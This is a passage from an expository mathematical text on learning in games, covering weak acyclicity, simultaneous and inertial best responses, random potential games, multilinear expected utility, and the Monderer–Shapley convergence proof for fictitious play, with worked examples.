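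$$(1 - \varepsilon^L)^m,$$

which goes to zero as $m$ grows. In his congestion games with $n$ players and $r$ roads, $L$ is at most $r\,n(n+1)/2$, or 18 for three drivers and three roads.

The same argument works if players choose at random among all their improving actions and not just the best ones. This can make a difference, as we can see in a game from Marden, Young and colleagues (2009), in *Payoff-Based Dynamics for Multiplayer Weakly Acyclic Games*:

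| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 0 | 0.1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Middle | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Down | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

The only pure equilibrium is (Up, Right). Best responses from (Middle, Left) lead to (Middle, Centre), (Down, Centre), (Down, Left) and back to (Middle, Left). Only one player can gain by moving at each of these profiles, so randomizing the order of moves does not break the cycle. The players can leave it if the row player moves from (Middle, Centre) to Up, which raises the row player's payoff from 0 to 0.1, although Down would raise it to 1. The column player can then move to Right. If every improving move is equally likely, the players have a one in four chance of leaving each time around the cycle, so they almost surely leave eventually. The game is therefore weakly acyclic under improving moves but not under best responses.

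Milchtaich's second paper proves that a game is weakly acyclic exactly when it has a weak potential, a function that rises along at least one improving move from every joint action that is not an equilibrium. One such function is minus the number of steps to the nearest equilibrium. In the game above, it is −3 at (Middle, Left) and −2 at (Middle, Centre). From (Middle, Centre), it rises to −1 if the row player moves Up and falls to −5 if the row player moves Down. A weak potential therefore guarantees that some improving move raises it, but not that self-interested players will choose that move.

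A game can have a pure equilibrium without being weakly acyclic. *Satisficing Paths to Equilibrium, Generalized Weakly Acyclic Games, and Learning* (Yongacoglu, Hickey and colleagues, 2024) gives a three-by-three game with an equilibrium at (Top, Left), where both players get 9. Four of the other joint actions form a cycle in which each player gets 1 or 2, and a player who switches out of the cycle gets 0. The players therefore never leave the cycle, although both would do far better at the equilibrium.

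Even so, weak acyclicity is much more common than the finite improvement property. Johnston, Savery and colleagues (2026), in *Game connectivity and adaptive dynamics in many-action games*, study games without ties that have at least one pure equilibrium. As the number of players or actions grows, the share of these games without a best-response cycle goes to zero. But with three players and very many actions, about 98.7% of them have a best-response path from every non-equilibrium joint action to *every* pure equilibrium. With four players the share is about 99.998%. Two-player games are an exception, because as their number of actions grows, the share that are weakly acyclic goes to zero if players can move only to best responses, but to one if they can make any improving move.

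So players who take turns at random will often reach a pure equilibrium even in games without a potential. Heinrich, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Best-Response Dynamics, Playing Sequences, and Convergence to Equilibrium in Random Games*, find that the order of moves is essentially irrelevant in potential games, which is the advantage of a potential, but makes an extreme difference across games in general. When those games are large, players who take turns in a fixed rotation rarely reach a pure equilibrium, even if one exists.

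### When everyone moves at once

All of these results assume that players move one at a time, at least sometimes. If two players in the matching game start from a mismatch and always best-respond simultaneously, they mismatch forever, and the potential never rises.

Simultaneous moves can also lower the potential. In the congestion example with three drivers, Road A takes 10 minutes per driver on it and Road B always takes 25. If all three start on B, each expects to need only 10 minutes on A. They all switch, and A takes 30 minutes. Each now expects to save 5 minutes by returning to B, so they all return, and Φ falls from −60 to −75. The three drivers alternate between the two roads forever. They end up in this cycle from every start except the three equilibria, where two drivers are on A and one is on B.

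Inertia, a chance that a player repeats their last action, solves this problem. In the version that Johnston and colleagues describe, each player independently updates with some probability $p$ in each round. Players who update choose a best response to the others' last actions, and the rest repeat their own. Two mismatched players in the matching game reach a match if exactly one of them updates, which has probability $2p(1-p)$. With $p = 1/2$, this probability is 1/2 in each round. With $p = 0.99$, it is about 2%, so the mismatch lasts around 50 rounds on average. The three drivers have at least a 3/8 chance of reaching an equilibrium in each round when $p = 1/2$.

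With $n$ players, any given player is the only one to update with probability $p(1-p)^{n-1}$. Since this is positive, the players always have some chance of following a one-at-a-time path to an equilibrium, and Milchtaich's bound applies again. Best responses with inertia therefore converge almost surely in every finite game without ties that is weakly acyclic under best responses.

Yongacoglu and colleagues describe a similar rule for improvements in general. A player who is best-responding keeps their action, and any other player picks at random among their current action and the actions that do at least as well. They define weak acyclicity slightly more broadly, allowing several players to move in the same step of a path, and observe that weakly acyclic games in this sense are the largest class for which the rule is guaranteed to reach a pure equilibrium.

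Players do not even need to see each other's actions. In one of the rules that Marden and colleagues propose, each player has a usual action and remembers the payoff it last gave. In each round, the player tries a random action with small probability ε and otherwise repeats the usual one. If the random action gives a higher payoff than the remembered one, it becomes the usual action. When ε is small, two players seldom experiment in the same round, so changes mostly happen one at a time. Marden and colleagues prove that in any weakly acyclic game, if ε is small enough, the players are at a pure equilibrium with probability as close to 1 as we like in every sufficiently late round. The players never settle completely because they keep experimenting.

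### Simultaneous best responses in random potential games

The matching game and the three drivers might be unusual cases. In *Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games*, Ashkenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and Plumb (2025) study what happens in a typical potential game when everyone best-responds at once without inertia. They give each player $m$ actions and draw the potential of every joint action independently from the same continuous distribution. Each player's utility is the potential plus a constant. This omits the terms $d_i(a_{-i})$ that a general potential game may have, but they do not affect best responses.

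With two players, simultaneous play consists of two separate sequences of alternating best responses. The row player's action in round 2 is a response to the column player's action in round 1, which was a response to the row player's action in round 0. These actions belong to one sequence, and the remaining actions form the other. Each sequence climbs the potential and ends at a pure equilibrium. If both end at the same equilibrium, the players stay there. If they end at different ones, $(a, b)$ and $(a', b')$, the players alternate between $(a, b')$ and $(a', b)$ forever. In the matching game, one sequence ends at (Top, Left) and the other at (Bottom, Right), so the players alternate between the two mismatches.

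In a large random game, the two sequences will usually end at different equilibria because there are many of them. A joint action is an equilibrium if its potential is the highest of the $2m-1$ values in its row and column, which has probability $1/(2m-1)$. The expected number of pure equilibria is therefore $m^2/(2m-1)$, as *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games* (Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang, 2026) reports. When each player has 50 actions, this is about 25.

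Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues prove that, for any ε > 0 and large enough $m$, the players enter a two-cycle within

$$\frac{\log \varepsilon}{\log (3/4)}$$

rounds with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$. For a probability of 99%, that is about 16 rounds, however many actions there are beyond the required minimum. The process is so fast because good values soon become hard to beat. After the first best response in a sequence, the current value is the highest of about $m$ draws. The other player compares it with about $m$ new draws, so there is roughly an even chance that none of them is better and the sequence stops. If it continues, the new value is the highest of about $2m$ draws, and the chance of stopping at the next comparison is about 2/3.

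With three players the process does not split in this way, because each best response depends on the last actions of two other players. In simulations by Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues, three players who best-respond simultaneously, unlike two players, nearly always reach a pure equilibrium when each has 50 or 100 actions. So do four players with 50 actions each. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues have no proof for three players, but they conjecture that the same is true of larger groups.

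Further tests apply simultaneous best responses to games that only resemble potential games, with the players' payoffs drawn from normal distributions with correlation λ. At λ = 1, the players have identical payoffs. For two players with 50 actions each, the chance of ending in a two-cycle reaches 90% only when λ is at least 0.9. With 500 actions, 0.75 is enough. For three players, convergence to equilibrium remains very likely when λ is high, and takes fewer than 100 rounds on average when λ is at least 0.9. In the same range, with 50 actions each, simultaneous best responses were about a thousand times faster than softmax policy gradient, which gradually shifts probability towards actions with higher payoffs. However, the equilibria they reached tended to have slightly lower payoffs.

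A result on alternating moves may help explain why less correlation is needed in larger games. In *Best-Response Dynamics in Two-Person Random Games with Correlated Payoffs*, Mimun, Quattropani and Scarsini (2022) let the two players' payoffs at each joint action be identical with probability $p$ and independent otherwise. They prove that for any positive $p$, alternating best responses reach a pure equilibrium with probability approaching 1 as the number of actions grows. Since simultaneous play by two players consists of two alternating sequences, it must then end either at an equilibrium or in a two-cycle between two of them.

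The game between the three drivers above has an exact potential, yet under simultaneous best responses they alternate forever from five of the eight possible starting points. The drivers are interchangeable, so those on the same road always want to make the same switch at the same time. This kind of symmetry is common in congestion games, but independent random draws almost never produce it, so the simulations with three and four players do not show that simultaneous best responses will converge in a particular potential game.

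## Multilinear expected utility and what follows from it

When the three drivers all switch roads at once, they can lower the potential because each expects the other two to stay put. Mixed strategies let us measure how much such simultaneous moves lower the potential, and show when smaller moves avoid the decrease. We use the mixed extension of the game, in which players choose probability distributions over actions and receive expected utilities.

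### Linear in one player's strategy at a time

Every term in the formula for expected utility contains exactly one of player $i$'s probabilities. Grouping the terms by player $i$'s action gives

$$u_i(x) = \sum_{a_i} x_i(a_i)\, u_i(a_i, x_{-i}).$$

The numbers $u_i(a_i, x_{-i})$ form player $i$'s utility vector. They depend on the others' strategies but not on $x_i$, so $u_i$ is linear in $x_i$ when the others' strategies are fixed. The same argument applies to each other player's strategy, so $u_i$ is multilinear, meaning linear in each player's strategy separately. Multilinearity relies on the players randomising independently.

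Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, notes that expected utility is the only way to extend payoffs from pure to mixed strategies that is linear in each player's strategy. Linearity lets us write the payoff as a weighted average over one player's pure actions, then do the same for each of the other players, until only the payoffs of pure joint actions remain.

A multilinear function need not be linear when several players move together. In the unequal coordination game, let $p$ be the probability of Top and $q$ the probability of Left. The common expected utility, which is also the potential, is

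$$\Phi(p,q) = 2pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 1 - p - q + 3pq.$$

For any fixed $q$, this is a straight line in $p$. But if both probabilities equal $t$, it becomes the parabola $1 - 2t + 3t^2$, so strategies shared by several players need separate treatment.

A pure best response always exists because expected utility is linear in a player's own strategy. Nash adds that a joint strategy is an equilibrium exactly when every action a player uses with positive probability is a best response. With two players, the resulting indifference conditions are linear equations in the opponent's probabilities. With three, they contain products of the two opponents' probabilities, and the solutions can be irrational even if all payoffs are whole numbers. In Nash's three-player poker game, the first player opens on a high card with probability $(21 - \sqrt{321})/10$, or about 0.308.

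### Potentials survive mixing

Lemma 2.10 in Monderer and Shapley's paper establishes that a finite game has an exact potential if and only if its mixed extension has one. To find the potential of the mixed extension, take the expectation of Φ:

$$\Phi(x) = \sum_a \Big(\prod_j x_j(a_j)\Big)\,\Phi(a).$$

The proof starts from the decomposition $u_i(a) = \Phi(a) + d_i(a_{-i})$, where $d_i$ does not depend on player $i$'s action. Taking expectations gives $u_i(x) = \Phi(x) + d_i(x_{-i})$. If player $i$ alone changes strategy, $d_i(x_{-i})$ stays the same, so the change in $u_i$ equals the change in $\Phi$. Conversely, a potential for the mixed extension is also a potential for the original game, because pure strategies are special cases of mixed ones. For a weighted potential, the same argument works with $w_i\Phi$ in place of $\Phi$.

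A player's best responses, including mixed ones, are therefore the strategies that maximise Φ against the others' current strategies. *Regular Potential Games* (Swenson, Murray and Kar, 2017) uses this to replace any weighted potential game with the identical-interest game in which every player's utility is Φ, which has the same equilibria.

The derivative of Φ with respect to the probability $x_i(a_i)$ is $\Phi(a_i, x_{-i})$, which equals $u_i(a_i, x_{-i}) - d_i(x_{-i})$. The gradient of Φ in player $i$'s strategy is therefore player $i$'s utility vector minus a constant that is the same for every action. In Monderer and Shapley's Prisoner's Dilemma, against a cooperator, the utility vector is 9 for Defect and 6 for Cooperate, while the gradient is 3 and 0. Because probabilities must sum to one, a player who raises the probability of one action must lower the others by the same total, so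 the constant 6 cancels and has no effect on incentives.

### What happens when several players move

Suppose each player $i$ changes strategy from $x_i$ to $x_i + \delta_i$, where the entries of $\delta_i$ sum to zero. The formula for Φ works for any lists of numbers, not only probabilities, so we can put $\delta_i$ in player $i$'s place. With two players, multilinearity lets us multiply out as we would a product of two brackets:

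$$\Phi(x_1+\delta_1, x_2+\delta_2) = \Phi(x_1,x_2) + \Phi(\delta_1,x_2) + \Phi(x_1,\delta_2) + \Phi(\delta_1,\delta_2).$$

With $n$ players there are $2^n$ terms, one for each set of players who move:

$$\Phi(x+\delta) - \Phi(x) = \sum_i \Phi(\delta_i, x_{-i}) + \sum_{i<j} \Phi(\delta_i, \delta_j, x_{-ij}) + \dots + \Phi(\delta_1, \dots, \delta_n).$$

Here $x_{-ij}$ lists the strategies of everyone except $i$ and $j$. The expansion is exact and stops after the term in which all $n$ players move.

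The first sum consists of the players' own gains. By linearity, $\Phi(\delta_i, x_{-i})$ is the change in Φ if player $i$ moves alone, and this is player $i$'s change in utility. Each term in the second sum measures how much one player's gain changes because another player has moved too:

$$\Phi(\delta_i,\delta_j,x_{-ij}) = \Phi(\text{both move}) - \Phi(\text{only } i) - \Phi(\text{only } j) + \Phi(\text{neither}).$$

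In the matching game, $\Phi(p,q) = 1 - p - q + 2pq$. Suppose the players mismatch at (Top, Right), so $p = 1$ and $q = 0$. Each would gain 1 by switching alone. If both switch, the two gains add up to 2, but the two-mover term is −2, so Φ stays at 0.

If each player shifts only a fraction λ of their probability to the other action, the gains add up to $2\lambda$ and the two-mover term is $-2\lambda^2$, so Φ rises by $2\lambda(1-\lambda)$, which is positive for any λ strictly between 0 and 1. Inertia works for the same reason as these small steps in mixed strategies, since two mismatched players who each update with probability λ reach a match in one round with probability $2\lambda(1-\lambda)$.

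If all three drivers start on Road A, each saves 5 minutes by moving to B alone. When all three move, each of the three two-mover terms is −10, and the single three-mover term is zero because the travel time on each road is affine in the number of drivers. The total change in Φ is $15 - 30 = -15$, as before. If each driver instead moves to B with probability λ, the expected change is $15\lambda - 30\lambda^2$, which is positive when λ is below 1/2 and largest at λ = 1/4.

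More generally, suppose every player shifts a fraction λ of the way towards some target strategy. A term with $k$ movers then has a factor of $\lambda^k$, so for small λ the players' own gains dominate unless they sum to zero. We can put a number on "small" for two players. Let $G$ be the sum of what they would gain by going all the way to their targets alone, and $R$ the difference between the highest and lowest values of Φ. The two-mover term for a full move adds two values of Φ and subtracts two others, so it is at least $-2R$. Hence

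$$\Phi(x + \delta) - \Phi(x) \ge \lambda G - 2\lambda^2 R,$$

and Φ rises whenever λ is positive and less than $G/(2R)$. In the matching example, $G = 2$ and $R = 1$, so the bound allows every λ below 1, which is exactly right. The step size in fictitious play shrinks roughly as one over the number of rounds, which makes the expansion useful there.

Another way to control the later terms is to bound them all at once, as Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026), in *(Doubly) Exponential Lower Bounds for Follow the Regularized Leader in Potential Games*, do:

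$$\Phi(x+\delta) - \Phi(x) \ge \sum_i \Phi(\delta_i, x_{-i}) - \frac{L}{2}\,\|\delta\|^2.$$

The constant $L$ limits how fast the gradient of Φ can change. In the unequal coordination game, if $p$ changes by $s$ and $q$ by $t$, the two-mover term is $3st$, which is at least $-\tfrac{3}{2}(s^2+t^2)$, so $L = 3$ is enough. A learning rule therefore has one-step improvement if the players' own gains always exceed $L/2$ times the squared length of the move. If players move one at a time, no correction is needed, and any rule that never lowers the mover's expected utility also never lowers Φ.

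### Stationary points are equilibria

In optimisation, a point is first-order stationary if no small feasible move raises the function at a positive rate. Moving from $x$ towards another joint strategy $x'$ changes Φ at an initial rate of $\langle x'-x, \nabla\Phi(x)\rangle$, the sum of each change in probability times the matching entry of the gradient. By the expansion, this is what the players would gain in total if each moved from $x_i$ to $x'_i$ alone. Since each player's strategy can vary freely within its own set, we can maximise the sum one player at a time:

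$$\max_{x'} \langle x'-x, \nabla\Phi(x)\rangle = \sum_i \text{gap}_i(x).$$

The left-hand side is the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker gap, a standard measure of how far a point is from being stationary. It is zero exactly when every best-response gap is zero, so the first-order stationary points of Φ are exactly the Nash equilibria. With a weighted potential, we divide each player's gap by $w_i$, and the conclusion is the same.

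Stationarity concerns only small moves, but at a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain from a large deviation either. Because Φ is multilinear, it is linear in each player's own strategy, so if a small move by one player does not help, a large move in the same direction doesn't either. Without this linearity, a function can be flat at one point and higher somewhere far away.

For approximate equilibria, Anagnostides, Tewolde and colleagues (2025) warn in *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization* that the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker gap is the sum of the players' gaps, whereas an ε-Nash equilibrium is defined by only the largest. A Karush–Kuhn–Tucker gap of ε therefore guarantees an ε-Nash equilibrium, but an ε-Nash equilibrium can have a Karush–Kuhn–Tucker gap as large as $n\varepsilon$. For example, when both players in the unequal coordination game toss fair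 coins, each has a gap of 1/4, so the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker gap is 1/2.

A stationary point on the boundary can have a non-zero gradient. At (Bottom, Right), the derivatives of Φ with respect to $p$ and $q$ are both −1. Both probabilities are zero there, so the players can only increase them, and any small increase lowers Φ. If they increase both to $t$, the potential is $1 - 2t + 3t^2$, which exceeds its starting value of 1 only when $t$ is above 2/3. (Bottom, Right) is therefore a local maximum of Φ, although (Top, Left) is better for both players.

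### Why mixed equilibria are saddles

The mixed equilibrium of the unequal coordination game is at $p = q = 1/3$, where Φ = 2/3 and both derivatives are zero. If the probabilities change by $s$ and $t$, then

$$\Phi\big(\tfrac13 + s, \tfrac13 + t\big) = \tfrac23 + 3st.$$

If only one player changes their probability, Φ stays the same. If both raise or both lower their probabilities by 0.1, Φ rises by 0.03. If one player raises theirs by 0.1 and the other lowers theirs by 0.1, Φ falls by 0.03. The equilibrium is therefore a saddle point of Φ.

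The same structure appears in the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. To compute it, we drop one probability per player, since it follows from the others. The derivative of Φ with respect to one of player $i$'s remaining probabilities is then the payoff difference between that action and the dropped one, divided by $w_i$ if the potential is weighted. This difference does not depend on player $i$'s own strategy, so differentiating again with respect to any of player $i$'s probabilities gives zero. The Hessian therefore has a block of zeros on the diagonal for each player. In the unequal coordination game it is

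$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 3 \\ 3 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues 3 and −3. In general, the eigenvalues sum to the diagonal entries, which are all zero. Unless all the eigenvalues are zero, some are positive and some negative, and a stationary point in the interior is a saddle.

No interior point can be a strict local maximum, even if the Hessian is zero, because Φ does not change when one player moves alone from an interior equilibrium. An interior point $x$ cannot even be a non-strict local maximum unless Φ is constant. Suppose no point near $x$ has a higher potential, and player 1 moves slightly. Φ is linear in player 1's strategy, so if it fell in one direction it would rise in the opposite one. It must therefore stay the same, so the new point is also a local maximum. The same argument applies to each other player in turn. The players can reach every point close to $x$ in this way,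 so Φ is constant around $x$ and, because it is a polynomial, constant everywhere.

Gradient flow, which continuously follows the steepest feasible direction, always approaches a single point in a finite potential game because the expected potential is a polynomial. *Follow the Regularized Leader Does Not Converge in Constrained Optimization* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2026) points this out and also constructs an infinitely differentiable function, not a polynomial, on which one coordinate of gradient flow keeps swinging between −1 and 1 forever, more and more slowly.

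Degenerate cases do exist. Swenson and colleagues give an identical-interest game where both players get 0 in the top row whatever the column player does, and 1 or −1 in the bottom row:

| Common payoff | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom | 1 | −1 |

If the row player chooses Top, the column player is indifferent, and Top remains a best response as long as the probability of Left is at most 1/2. The game therefore has a continuum of equilibria. Swenson and colleagues prove that such games are exceptional, because almost all potential games are regular. In a regular game, at each equilibrium, each player uses every action that is a best response, and the Hessian, restricted to the actions in use, is invertible. The result holds separately for weighted potential games, exact potential games and identical-interest games. It does not follow from the older theorem that almost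 all games are regular, because potential games are a negligible fraction of all games.

In a regular potential game, the number of equilibria is finite and odd, as in the matching and unequal coordination games, which have three each. Every pure equilibrium is strict, so for small moves away from it the first-order losses outweigh the higher-order terms, and the equilibrium is a strict local maximum of Φ. At every mixed equilibrium, the restricted Hessian is invertible with zeros on its diagonal, so the equilibrium is a saddle. At least two players mix at such an equilibrium, because the restricted Hessian would be zero if only one did. If exactly two players mix, they must use the same number of actions, and Φ curves upwards in as many independent directions as it curves downwards.

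### Ordinal potentials need not survive

Ordinal potentials ignore the sizes of gains, which matter once players randomise. The following game has an ordinal potential, but its mixed extension does not:

| Payoffs | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row a | 0, 0 | 0, 2 | 0, 1 |
| Row b | 10, 1 | −1, 0 | −1, 2 |

| Ordinal potential | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
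| Row a | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Row b | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Every profitable switch between pure actions raises the number in the second table, and every unprofitable one lowers it. Pure improvement paths therefore cannot cycle, and they all end at (Row a, Column 2).

Now let the column player also use the mixture $m$, which puts probability 0.2 on Column 1 and 0.8 on Column 2. The players can then improve in a cycle:

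1. From (a, $m$), the row player moves to b, and their expected payoff rises from 0 to 1.2.
2. From (b, $m$), the column player moves to Column 3 and goes from 0.2 to 2.
3. From (b, Column 3), the row player moves to a and goes from −1 to 0.
4. From (a, Column 3), the column player returns to $m$ and goes from 1 to 1.6.

Any ordinal potential would have to rise at all four steps and yet return to its starting value. The expectation of the ordinal potential in the table, for example, falls from 4.2 to 1.2 at the first step. Row b is worse than Row a against two of the three columns, but the payoff of 10 against Column 1 outweighs a likely loss of 1.

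Aner Sela gave the first example of this kind in 1992. The cycle above requires the column player to pass up a better move at the last step, since Column 2 would yield 2 instead of 1.6 and lead directly to the equilibrium. The example therefore shows that improvement in mixed strategies can cycle, but not that best responses do.

### Frequencies and joint play

When two players alternate between the mismatches in the matching game, they earn less than they would by drawing actions independently from their empirical frequencies. Players can produce such correlated play without communicating, because they respond to the same history.

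Sela and Herreiner show how this can happen when players in fictitious play remember only the last few rounds. Consider a coordination game in which each player prefers a different match:

| Payoffs | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Suppose both players remember three rounds and have just played (Top, Right) three times. The row player now expects Right and switches to Bottom, while the column player expects Top and switches to Left, so they mismatch again. For the next three rounds, the row player remembers two Rights and one Left, and the column player remembers two Tops and one Bottom. A one-third chance of a payoff of 3 is worth more than a two-thirds chance of a payoff of 1, so they return to (Top, Right). Once both players have forgotten the round of (Bottom, Left), the cycle starts again.

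The row player plays Top, and the column player plays Right, in three quarters of all rounds. If they drew their actions independently with these frequencies, each of the two matches would occur with probability 3/16, and each player's expected payoff would be 3/4. In actual play they never match, and both get 0.

The game has an exact potential Φ, which is 1 at (Top, Left) and (Bottom, Right), 0 at (Top, Right) and −2 at (Bottom, Left). Φ is 1/4 at the empirical frequencies, but its average over the rounds is −1/2. In a two-by-two game, the average minus the value at the empirical frequencies equals the coefficient of $pq$ in Φ times the covariance between playing Top and playing Left. Here the coefficient is 4 and the covariance is −3/16, so the difference is −3/4. A learning rule can therefore raise Φ at the empirical frequencies without raising the players' average payoffs.

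With two players, the frequencies still correctly measure how any *fixed* action would have done. Expected utility is linear in the opponent's strategy, so the average payoff of Top against the opponent's past actions equals its expected payoff against the opponent's frequencies. With three or more players, the two can differ. Suppose players 1 and 2 alternate between (Top, Left) and (Bottom, Right), and player 3 can bet that they will play one of these two pairs, winning 1 if they do and losing 2 if they do not. If players 1 and 2 chose independently according to their separate frequencies, they would play one of these pairs half the time and the bet would have an expected payoff of −1/2, but against their actual play it would have won 1 in every round.

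## Fictitious play and the Monderer–Shapley convergence proof

Under fictitious play, all players choose their actions at the same time, which is how the three drivers lowered the potential. But each round changes the players' empirical frequencies less than the one before, and small simultaneous moves raise Φ unless the players have almost nothing to gain. Monderer and Shapley (1996) proved in *Fictitious play property for games with identical interests* that the frequencies approach the set of Nash equilibria in every finite identical-interest game. The proof also works for any exact or weighted potential.

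### The rule

Let $x_i(t)$ be the share of the first $t$ rounds in which player $i$ played each action. In round $t+1$, player $i$ plays a pure action $b_i$ that is a best response to $x_{-i}(t)$, as if the others drew their actions independently from their past frequencies. The first actions are arbitrary, and so is the choice between tied best responses. If we also write $b_i$ for the strategy that puts all its probability on that action, the frequencies become

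$$x_i(t+1) = x_i(t) + \frac{b_i - x_i(t)}{t+1}.$$

After nine rounds, for example, the next action moves the frequencies a tenth of the way towards itself.

### The proof

The proof first bounds the change in Φ in one round, then sums over the rounds, and finally shows that the best-response gaps go to zero.

**One round.** If player $i$ alone moved all the way from $x_i(t)$ to $b_i$, Φ would rise by $\text{gap}_i(x(t))$, because $b_i$ is a best response. Φ is linear in player $i$'s strategy, so moving $1/(t+1)$ of the way raises it by $1/(t+1)$ of the gap. The remaining terms of the multilinear expansion involve at least two movers, so each has a factor of $1/(t+1)^2$ or smaller. Hence

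$$\Phi(x(t+1)) - \Phi(x(t)) \ge \frac{1}{t+1}\sum_i \text{gap}_i(x(t)) - \frac{K}{(t+1)^2}.$$

The constant $K$ depends only on the game. If $R$ is the difference between the highest and lowest values of Φ, then before scaling, a term with $k$ movers is at least $-2^{k-1}R$. Adding these bounds over all groups of two or more players shows that $K = R(3^n - 2n - 1)/2$ is enough. For two players, this equals $2R$.

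**All rounds together.** Write $G(t)$ for the sum of the gaps after round $t$. Φ can rise by at most $R$ in total, and the numbers $1/(t+1)^2$ add up to less than 0.65. Adding the inequality over the first $T$ rounds therefore gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{G(t)}{t+1} \le R + 0.65K$$

for every $T$. Since the numbers $1/(t+1)$ have an infinite sum, $G(t)$ cannot stay above any positive level forever.

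**No late spikes.** It remains to show that $G(t)$ does not keep jumping up after long quiet periods. One round moves the frequencies by an amount of order $1/(t+1)$, so $G$ changes by at most $D/(t+1)$ for some constant $D$. If $G(t) \ge \varepsilon$ at some round, $G$ therefore stays above $\varepsilon/2$ for roughly the next $\varepsilon t/(2D)$ rounds. This stretch grows in proportion to $t$, which makes up for the shrinking weights $1/(t+1)$, and it adds at least

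$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{4D + 2\varepsilon}$$

to the sum above. Infinitely many such stretches would make the sum infinite, so $G(t)$ is below ε from some round on. This holds for every ε, so all the gaps go to zero and the frequencies approach the set of equilibria.

*Fictitious Play in Extensive-Form Games of Imperfect Information* (Castiglione and Arslan, 2025) follows Monderer and Shapley's original proof, which ends slightly differently. The bounded sum implies that the average gap goes to zero, so the share of rounds in which the gap exceeds ε also goes to zero. A lemma about slowly moving sequences then rules out these exceptions.

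### What the proof needs

The proof needs an exact potential so that the gains of different players add up in one function. If the potential is weighted, we divide player $i$'s gain by the weight $w_i$, and the rest of the proof is unchanged. By multilinearity, a player who alone moves a small fraction of the way to a best response gets exactly that fraction of the gain, and the corrections from players moving simultaneously are second order in that fraction.

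The steps $1/(t+1)$ have an infinite sum, so the frequencies can move far enough to reach an equilibrium. If the steps shrank like $1/t^2$, the frequencies might stop before reaching one. The squares of the steps $1/(t+1)$ have a finite sum, which limits the total loss in potential from simultaneous moves. With a constant step, simultaneous moves could lower the potential as much in round 1,000 as in round 1.

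Tie-breaking plays no role, because all of a player's best responses close the same gap.

Fictitious play uses the payoffs only to find best responses to mixed strategies. The theorem therefore covers every game in which the players have the same best responses to mixed strategies as in some identical-interest game, and this is how Monderer and Shapley define "identical interests". For example, we can add to the matching game an action that is always worse than the others. Changing its payoffs may destroy the potential, but does not affect fictitious play as long as the action is never a best response.

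This result and Julia Robinson's 1951 proof that the frequencies approach equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game together cover most two-by-two games. Monderer and Sela (1997), in *Fictitious Play and No-Cycling Conditions*, report that a two-by-two game has the same best responses as either an identical-interest game or a zero-sum game, provided that each player's gain from switching depends on what the other does. *Fictitious Play When Agents Are Not Expected-Utility Maximizers* (2026) uses the same kind of equivalence for players who do not maximize expected utility. If each player's preferred action changes only once as the probability of a given action by the opponent rises, play is identical to ordinary fictitious play in a suitable two-by-two game.

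### Two examples

In the unequal coordination game, let $p$ and $q$ be the shares of Top and Left, so that $\Phi = 1 - p - q + 3pq$. Suppose the players start with a mismatch at (Top, Right):

| Round | Actions | $p$ | $q$ | Φ at the frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Top, Right | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Bottom, Left | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.75 |
| 3 | Top, Left | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 4 | Top, Left | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1.1875 |

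After round 1, the row player could gain 1 by switching to Bottom and the column player could gain 2 by switching to Left. Both switch and mismatch again. But the frequencies move only halfway, so the players' own gains add 3/2 to Φ and the two-mover term subtracts only 3/4. The frequencies are now equal, so both players prefer the better match, (Top, Left), and play it from then on. For $t \ge 2$, Φ after round $t$ is $2 - 4/t + 3/t^2$, which approaches 2.

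The same rule can also lead to the worse equilibrium. If the players start at (Bottom, Right), neither ever wants to switch, and Φ stays at 1.

In the matching game, where $\Phi = 1 - p - q + 2pq$, the same start again leads to (Bottom, Left) in round 2 and to $p = q = 1/2$, where Φ = 1/2 and both players are indifferent. If they break the tie by playing (Top, Right), the frequencies become 2/3 and 1/3, and Φ falls to 4/9 because the gaps were zero and only the negative two-mover term was left. In round 4, each player's best response is to switch, which returns them to (Bottom, Left) and equal frequencies. If they always break ties this way, they mismatch in every round.

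Fictitious play can thus lower Φ in a single round, but this does not contradict the theorem. After an odd number of rounds $t$, Φ is $\tfrac12(1 - 1/t^2)$, so the decreases in Φ shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. The frequencies approach the mixed equilibrium at (1/2, 1/2), as the theorem requires, although both players get 0 in every round.

From this start, random tie-breaking would eventually lead the players to match. They face a new tie every second round until they match, and if each tosses a coin, they have an even chance of matching, after which they match forever. Kiatsupaibul, Pedrielli and colleagues (2024), in *Monte Carlo Fictitious Play for Finding Pure Nash Equilibria in Identical Interest Games*, use the same example and state that the frequencies converge to the mixed equilibrium under random tie-breaking, but this happens with probability zero. Random tie-breaking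 does not help with the opening beliefs of 3/4 described earlier, because the players then mismatch forever without facing a tie.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem concerns the frequencies of play, which can approach equilibrium even when the players fail to coordinate. *Strong Convergence to Mixed Equilibria in Fictitious Play* (2015) modifies the rule so that the players' current mixed strategies approach the set of equilibria, and proves that they do so in the games where the frequencies approach that set under ordinary fictitious play. Players near the mixed equilibrium of the matching game would then match about half the time.

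The frequencies also need not converge to a single equilibrium if there is a continuum of them. In the degenerate game from the previous section, both players get 0 if the row player chooses Top. If the row player chooses Bottom, both get 1 when the column player chooses Left and −1 when the column player chooses Right. Suppose they begin with ten rounds of (Top, Right). The column player has only faced Top and is indifferent, while the row player prefers Top as long as the share of Left is below 1/2. The column player can now play Left until Left's share reaches 2/5, then Right until it falls to 1/5, and repeat this cycle forever. The frequencies then never converge, even though every gap is zero throughout.

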